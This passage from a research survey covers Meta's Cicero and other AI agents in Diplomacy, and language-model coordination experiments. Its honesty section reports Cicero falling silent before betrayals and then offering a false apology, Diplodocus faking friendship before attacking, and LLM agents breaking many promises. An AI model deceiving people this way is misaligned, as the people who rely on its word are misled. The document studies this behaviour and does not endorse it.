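Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. A model trained on human games uses the board and the conversation to estimate how likely each set of orders is. These estimates are the anchor policies. Austria's message should raise the estimated probability of an Austrian move from Vienna to Bohemia and of Italian support from Tyrolia.

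The planner then uses piKL to shift these predictions towards orders that have higher expected value. It does this separately for Cicero and each of the other six players, using only the conversation between those two, so Turkey's predicted orders do not depend on a deal between Italy and Austria that Turkey has not seen. The planner assumes a mixture of λ values for the other players, as Diplodocus did, and then combines the six predictions.

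Cicero then chooses its own orders to score well against these predictions, with a small penalty for orders that do not fit the conversation. With the penalty weight λ at 0.003, Cicero prefers orders that people would choose 1 percent of the time to orders they would choose half the time only if the rarer orders are worth about 1.2 percentage points more in score.

Those orders become Cicero's half of the intent. For Austria's half, Cicero considers only orders that a person might plausibly propose at this point and that its planner predicts Austria might accept. It then picks the ones that help it most, in this case Austrian support for an Italian move into Bulgaria.

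The language model turns the intent into candidate messages, and several filters remove bad ones. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes three main kinds:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as a wrong country name or a remark that doesn't follow from the conversation. They rejected 53 percent of messages in Cicero's games with people.
- Another filter rejects a message if it would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely to a reader, which suggests that the text contradicts the plan. It rejected about 19 percent.
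- A third filter estimates how each of eight candidates would change the recipient's orders, and so Cicero's expected score. If the candidates differ enough, it drops the worst three. This keeps Cicero from announcing an attack to its victim.

Cicero sends Austria the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Austria replies that its unit in Serbia will support the move from Greece to Bulgaria. Cicero repeats the whole calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

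### Responding to promises that may be false

During play, Cicero relies on its planner, not a separate lie detector, to reject claims that are too good to be true. In another example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees and promises to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will leave, so it withdraws its own fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 percent chance of an attack and attacks Edinburgh.

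England may also agree on the condition that France abandons Kiel and Holland. Cicero then withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because its planner calculates that giving up both places would leave it too exposed.

To judge positions like these, Cicero uses a second network trained by self-play with a human anchor. The self-play games contain only orders, because simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation. Human players' orders still reflect their conversations. Suppose that in recorded games France attacks Ruhr half the time and Munich half the time, always with matching German support. If a program drew each country's orders separately, the support would match only half the time. The anchor therefore covers the orders of all seven players jointly, which keeps matching orders together.

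### Forty games in an online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held as part of the league.

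Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the score over 40 games, 1.8 times an even share among seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that this is more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 percent, but the seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over an even share is large for 40 games, given that the standard error in the Diplodocus tournament was about 4 points after 50 games.

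The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues told players only afterwards that a program had been in their games. They wanted to avoid what had happened in earlier no-press games, when some people tried to find the agent in order to attack it. One player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game, but nobody raised it during play. The short turns may have helped hide the agent, since people also make mistakes when hurried. The league therefore shows how Cicero does with people who think it is human.

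The league tested only the complete Cicero system, not versions that played without messages, planned without a human anchor, or only imitated people. The expert ratings show that intents improved the messages, but not that better messages won games. The evidence for the anchor is also indirect because it comes from the no-press tournament, where Diplodocus did far better than DORA. Diplodocus scored about as well there without conversation as Cicero did in the league, although the two faced different people under different conditions.

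### A second look in 2024

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to study Cicero's communication separately from its play. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people came from Diplomacy forums and knew they would be playing with a program. They entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation. During the negotiation, they marked their own lies and the messages they thought were lies, and guessed which opponents were programs.

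Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. They also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centres to 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a message as persuasive if it suggested an order that the recipient had not planned and then gave. Both people and Cicero made such suggestions in about 8 percent of their messages. These are the shares that succeeded:

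| Sender | Recipient: a person | Recipient: Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were also better at telling which players were bots than they had been in the league. The study scored their guesses with an F-score, which is 1 if a player identifies every bot and mistakes no person for one. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that people can reliably identify Cicero, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score was calculated in the usual way, a player who called everyone a bot would also have got about 0.8.

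To test whether talking helps Cicero win, researchers ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero took all seven seats. Three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games the messages were ordinary, in another third only content about orders got through, and in the rest Cicero sent random messages from old games. The best condition added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

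Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strategy explains its wins better than its communication does, and the persuasion results support this. But the 180 games included no people, and copies of Cicero respond to persuasion less often than people do, so messages could matter more in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a more direct test, a version of the human games in which Cicero could exchange only the content about orders.

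### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They count a message as honest if it matches the orders Cicero plans to give when it sends it. The intent makes a match likely, and the second filter removes some messages that don't match. In a test, that filter caught 65 percent of mismatches.

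*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, uses a broader standard and lists Cicero among AI systems that have learned to deceive. It defines deception as regularly causing others to hold false beliefs while pursuing a goal other than the truth, whatever the program planned when it wrote the message. Suppose Cicero promises Austria on Monday to leave Trieste alone, then changes its plan after talking to Turkey on Tuesday. The promise was honest by Meta's standard. But if Cicero attacks without warning Austria, Austria has acted on a false belief that Cicero created and benefits from.

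Cicero's design made it likely to go silent before betraying another player. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes this in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. Any honest message Cicero could send before a betrayal would have revealed the attack, so its filter rejected them all and Cicero stopped writing. On the next turn it often apologized and said it had not seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from the training games, where people often use it after a silence. The excuse usually worked once with each player, and Cicero kept the advantage it had gained.

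That apology is false, but checking it against Cicero's plan can't detect this because an intent lists only orders. The check also can't detect false statements about Cicero's feelings, its reasons or its other conversations.

The 2024 games give some idea of how often Cicero broke promises about orders. A program compared the moves that players had agreed to with the orders they gave:

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
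|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% |
| A person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| A person to a person | 1.5% |

Cicero thus broke its word about half as often as people did with each other. The figures are rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a broken alliance. Yet people thought that 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. These suspicions are a poor measure of lying, because people marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies and the recipients spotted only five of them.

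People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,100), compared with 2 percent of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. They had little reason to, because Cicero plans only for the current turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues list as a limitation.

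An agent can also mislead people without words. Zijlstra recalls a no-press game as Austria in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, took an Austrian home centre. It then repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason, which looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a small opening, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

### Language-model agents since Cicero

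Cicero needed a large archive of human games, but newer language models can play full Diplomacy without any special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score adds up survival time, supply centres and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 12B, came last with 29.4. The top five scores were too close to rank with confidence.

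The prompt made a large difference. The models tended to leave their units in place, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to push them to attack. Devstral-Small, playing France, then won nine games out of ten, up from three.

Negotiation did not always help the stronger player. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages it led by only 0.65, a difference that could be due to chance. Other countries stayed friendly to o3 even when it was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made it less likely to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also reports that negotiation can have counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as o1.

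Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to find promises and check them against the orders that followed. Over eight games each, four models broke 35 to 51 percent of their promises on average. They broke promises to support another unit 66 to 76 percent of the time, and promises to stay neutral 10 to 30 percent of the time. Staying neutral requires a player to do nothing, while a support order has to match the other player's move exactly. In the ranking games, the game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders, so some of these broken promises were probably mistakes.

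These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 percent, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. They again show how much the definition matters, though. In *SPIN-Bench*, more than 98 percent of the models' messages matched their stated objectives. A model can pass that test and still break its promises if its objectives change or it fails to carry them out.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labelled messages from webDiplomacy.net for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. For each tactic, players who used it more tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The tactics may not have caused the gains, since players with good prospects may have more to talk about. The language models used a different mix of tactics from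 people, and further training on human messages brought them closer. However, the 2024 study suggests that a more human style is not enough to make a negotiator persuasive.

Researchers have also used variants of the game to study groups of language models. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play rival states on a map of ancient China, each with its own historical persona. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, in which players earn points each year for the supply centres they hold beyond the number of their units. Keeping a large army lowers a player's score, and there is no single winner, so agents that trust each other enough to disarm can all do well.

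## Do language models coordinate with partners they have not met?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might share people's conventions without special training. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give this idea only limited support. Models know many human conventions but apply them inconsistently, and two models that each look for the "natural" signal can choose opposite signals. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models in simple games, the pairs often scored less than a safe option would have guaranteed. Few studies have paired language models with people.

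### Programs written by different models

Hayler and colleagues used nine small games, each built around one coordination problem, because a failure in a long game such as Hanabi can have many causes. Some are signalling games like the cat-and-dog game. In others, two players have to pick the same lever or take turns on a fragile bridge. The study tested two kinds of agent:

- A text agent reads the rules and the events so far, then chooses one move at a time.
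- A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either role.

The instructions told both kinds that they would play with independently created partners and should aim for a high score with them.

GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs. The table compares their average scores with what a pair can get without any convention. Tiny Hanabi is a two-move game in which the first player's choice of A or C can reveal a hidden card, while choosing B is safe.

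| Game | Safe score | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Similar game over ten rounds | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In the first three games, scores fall as the partners become less alike, much as they do for self-play agents in Hanabi. In the cat-and-dog game, many programs ordered the light settings and the animals, then matched the first setting with the first animal. Some listed the light as "on, off", so "on" meant cat, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Gemini's programs always decoded each other's signals correctly and averaged 10 together, but they averaged −1.63 with programs by other models.

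A similar problem arose with two cars driving in opposite directions through a tunnel with one narrow spot. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that let the car heading left go first, while GPT-5.2 wrote one that let the car heading right go first. Each rule works well when both cars run the same program. If they run different ones, either both cars wait or both try to enter.

### Two "natural" signals

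Text agents had the same trouble in the cat-and-dog game. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, who sees the pet. It wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better and that removing the barrier for 5 points was very safe. It still chose the light, with "on" meaning cat, because that could earn 10. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention, since a lit bulb could serve as a warning, and the pair lost 10 points.

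Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times to see how it generally plays. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light for both cats and dogs, so Bob could not learn from it which pet was there. Each model probably made up a code to fit the pet it saw, without checking what it would have done with the other one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the safe play of removing the barrier.

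A code would be worth using if copies of a model always chose the same one, so the researchers told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. Otherwise it turned the light on for both pets, so its copies had no consistent code to share.

Copies of a language model can coordinate when a simple rule picks out one option. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests copies of one model in games where players choose once, at the same time, and rotates the labels so that agents can't succeed just by favouring the first option. In Battle of the Sexes, two copies that both pick A each do better than in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where both players choose at random. The test only pairs copies, though, and a different model might pick the other option.

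Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in seven of the nine games. GPT-5.2 failed in 9 to 22 percent of episodes and Grok in 4 to 53 percent. The games are simple enough that a reliable pair should almost never fail, so even the lower rates count as high. Each pair also consisted of two copies of the same model, which should agree more easily than strangers.

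### More reasoning, newer models and different words

Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. Pairs of GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 in the cat-and-dog game at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often ended in a convention that the partner supposedly shared. Three larger and newer models did better with more effort. The table shows how often each one removed the barrier as Alice:

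| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than GPT-5.2, chose the safe play far less often. Gemini changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro signalled with the light, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice in all 20 of its games, with four different partners. These results give little basis for predicting how the more capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released would play.

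Rewording the rules without changing the payoffs also affected the models' choices. When the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. When they translated the rules into German, Qwen3-14B more often left the game for 1 point. Translation can also reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

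### When words help strangers agree

Names and pictures can give two models a focal point when the payoffs don't provide one. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes, Other-Play or off-belief learning would score only the safe 8 points. The programs averaged 9.53 across models because nearly all of them matched A with card 1 and C with card 2.

In the original version, the best code reverses the alphabetical match, with A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used this code and others kept the alphabetical match, so the average across models fell to 6.48. Hayler and colleagues saw the same conflict in a game where one lever gives a slightly higher reward, 1.01, and another has a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward. Either lever makes sense as a focal point,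 but the players need to choose the same one.

The best evidence that models share human habits comes from the game Hint-Guess. Both players see both hands, and each card has a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of her own cards as a hint. Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2C, and the hinter holds 1B and 3A. If the target is 2C, she should show 3A, which matches neither card, because she would have shown 1B if the target were 1B.

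People average 0.75 in this game, where 1 means every guess is correct, and text agents from four companies did about as well. In games built around four types of hint, the text agents always gave the hint people would give for three types, and did so 94 percent of the time for the hardest. They still made mistakes that people probably would not. In one game the hinter showed a 1B to indicate a 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed a different card because it had worked out an elaborate code in which 1B meant something else. Code agents did much worse because their programs mostly sorted the cards and matched them by position.

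### A shared statement of principles

Zero-shot coordination lets designers agree on a learning method in advance. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that every developer adds to the agent's instructions. Their version rules out any signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one, and any division of roles that the players could just as well swap. The agent must check each move against both rules.

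In the cat-and-dog game, every pair of text agents tested scored exactly 5 points with the definition. Without it, mixed pairs of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.9. Worked examples from three other games raised this average to 4.8, though one pair still averaged −1. These results come from only five games for each ordered pair. Code agents also improved with the definition, from −0.51 to 4.46 across models, but gained little in most of the other games.

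The definition has a drawback in games where players could form a convention. Over ten rounds, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without it and exactly 50 with it, because they played safe in every round. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, the score of code agents across models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. On the fragile bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent because each agent waited for the other to step on first. Its average score still improved from about −150 to −16, because it no longer incurred the 1,000-point penalty for a bridge collapse.

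The researchers also used an automated search to look for a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, and Grok 4.1 Fast tested them in two of the games. The result is a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. It helped Grok more than the hand-written version did and brought modest gains in play between different models.

Someone would still have to choose the text and persuade rival developers to adopt it. Hayler and colleagues assume that developers can agree, and compare the text to the "constitutions" that set safety rules for AI models. Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share high-level ideas, and a principle in plain words is closer to those than a common random seed is. But the two versions of the definition imply different actions in some games, so developers would need to agree on one.

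How much this matters depends on the game. If Alice removes the barrier, she earns 5 with any Bob who can recognise a cat, even if he has not read the definition. In the bridge game, two cautious agents need some other way to decide who goes first.

### Language models in Hanabi

Hayler and colleagues also tested text agents in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. The agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that self-play with a strong entropy bonus reaches, and neither definition helped.

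In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which was now useless, and had just drawn a red 1, which was playable. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out the red card, but the hint applied to both. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following the Good Touch Principle, a convention among experienced human players that partners only hint cards that will be played. Gemini was not, and GPT-5.2 lost the only life by playing the older card, the yellow 1.

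*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* tests 17 models on full Hanabi with two to five players, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All of these now have successors. The best averaged about 15 points under partial scoring, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, and the others below 10.

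Some of the shortfall is unrelated to conventions. When the models had to track past hints themselves, without a list from the game program, o3 lost about 1.2 points and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. The prompt also affects scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 6 with two players in SPIN-Bench and 14.2 in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*.

The mixed teams in that study put one Grok-3-mini among copies of o4-mini. In unmixed teams, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. In a five-player team, including one Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. One explanation is that the models relied on few private conventions that a new partner wouldn't know, like the simple hand-written bots that also score in the middle range with each other. With only two models and ten games for each team size, this is weak evidence that language models avoid the collapse seen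 in self-play agents.

*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) looks at a different skill, inferring why a partner gave a hint. A model could do this well and still play badly, since it also has to choose hints that its partner will understand.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* is the Hanabi test closest to human play. In it, DeepSeek-R1 did poorly with the two-player human proxies, even when its prompt described their conventions, but it did better in three-player games.

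### Partners who are people

Tests between models do not establish how well a model will coordinate with people. Hayler and colleagues did not test people in the cat-and-dog game. If more than three quarters of people took a lit bulb to mean "cat", Gemini 3 Pro's signal would earn more with them than the safe play, even though it failed with GPT-5.2. Two models could also agree on an alphabetical code that no person would think of. Failures between models do show that an agent misjudges how sure it can be of its partner, which could hurt it with people as well.

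Some studies compare models and people without pairing them. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) has people and models play The Mind with the same set of artificial partners. In this card game, two players must lay down all their cards in ascending order and choose only when to play. The study can compare how people and models adapt to their partners, but it doesn't measure how well they play with each other.

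*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) also paired models with people, in a word game where hints must help a teammate but not an opponent. Models played worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare words by how similarly people use them.

Prompting can help models coordinate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models cooperated at least as much as people in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but did worse in coordination games. Asking a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved its coordination. People who played with such a model were also more likely to think it was human, but this does not show that they coordinated better with it.

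*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) is the most direct test of whether models and people can develop a convention together. Participants played 50 rounds with either another person or GPT-5, without knowing which, and took turns directing and matching. GPT-5 received the same instructions and also played with copies of itself. People and GPT-5 each formed conventions with their own kind, but not with each other. The 109 participants who finished were undergraduates at one institution, and GPT-5 is older than every GPT model that Hayler and colleagues tested except GPT-5 mini.
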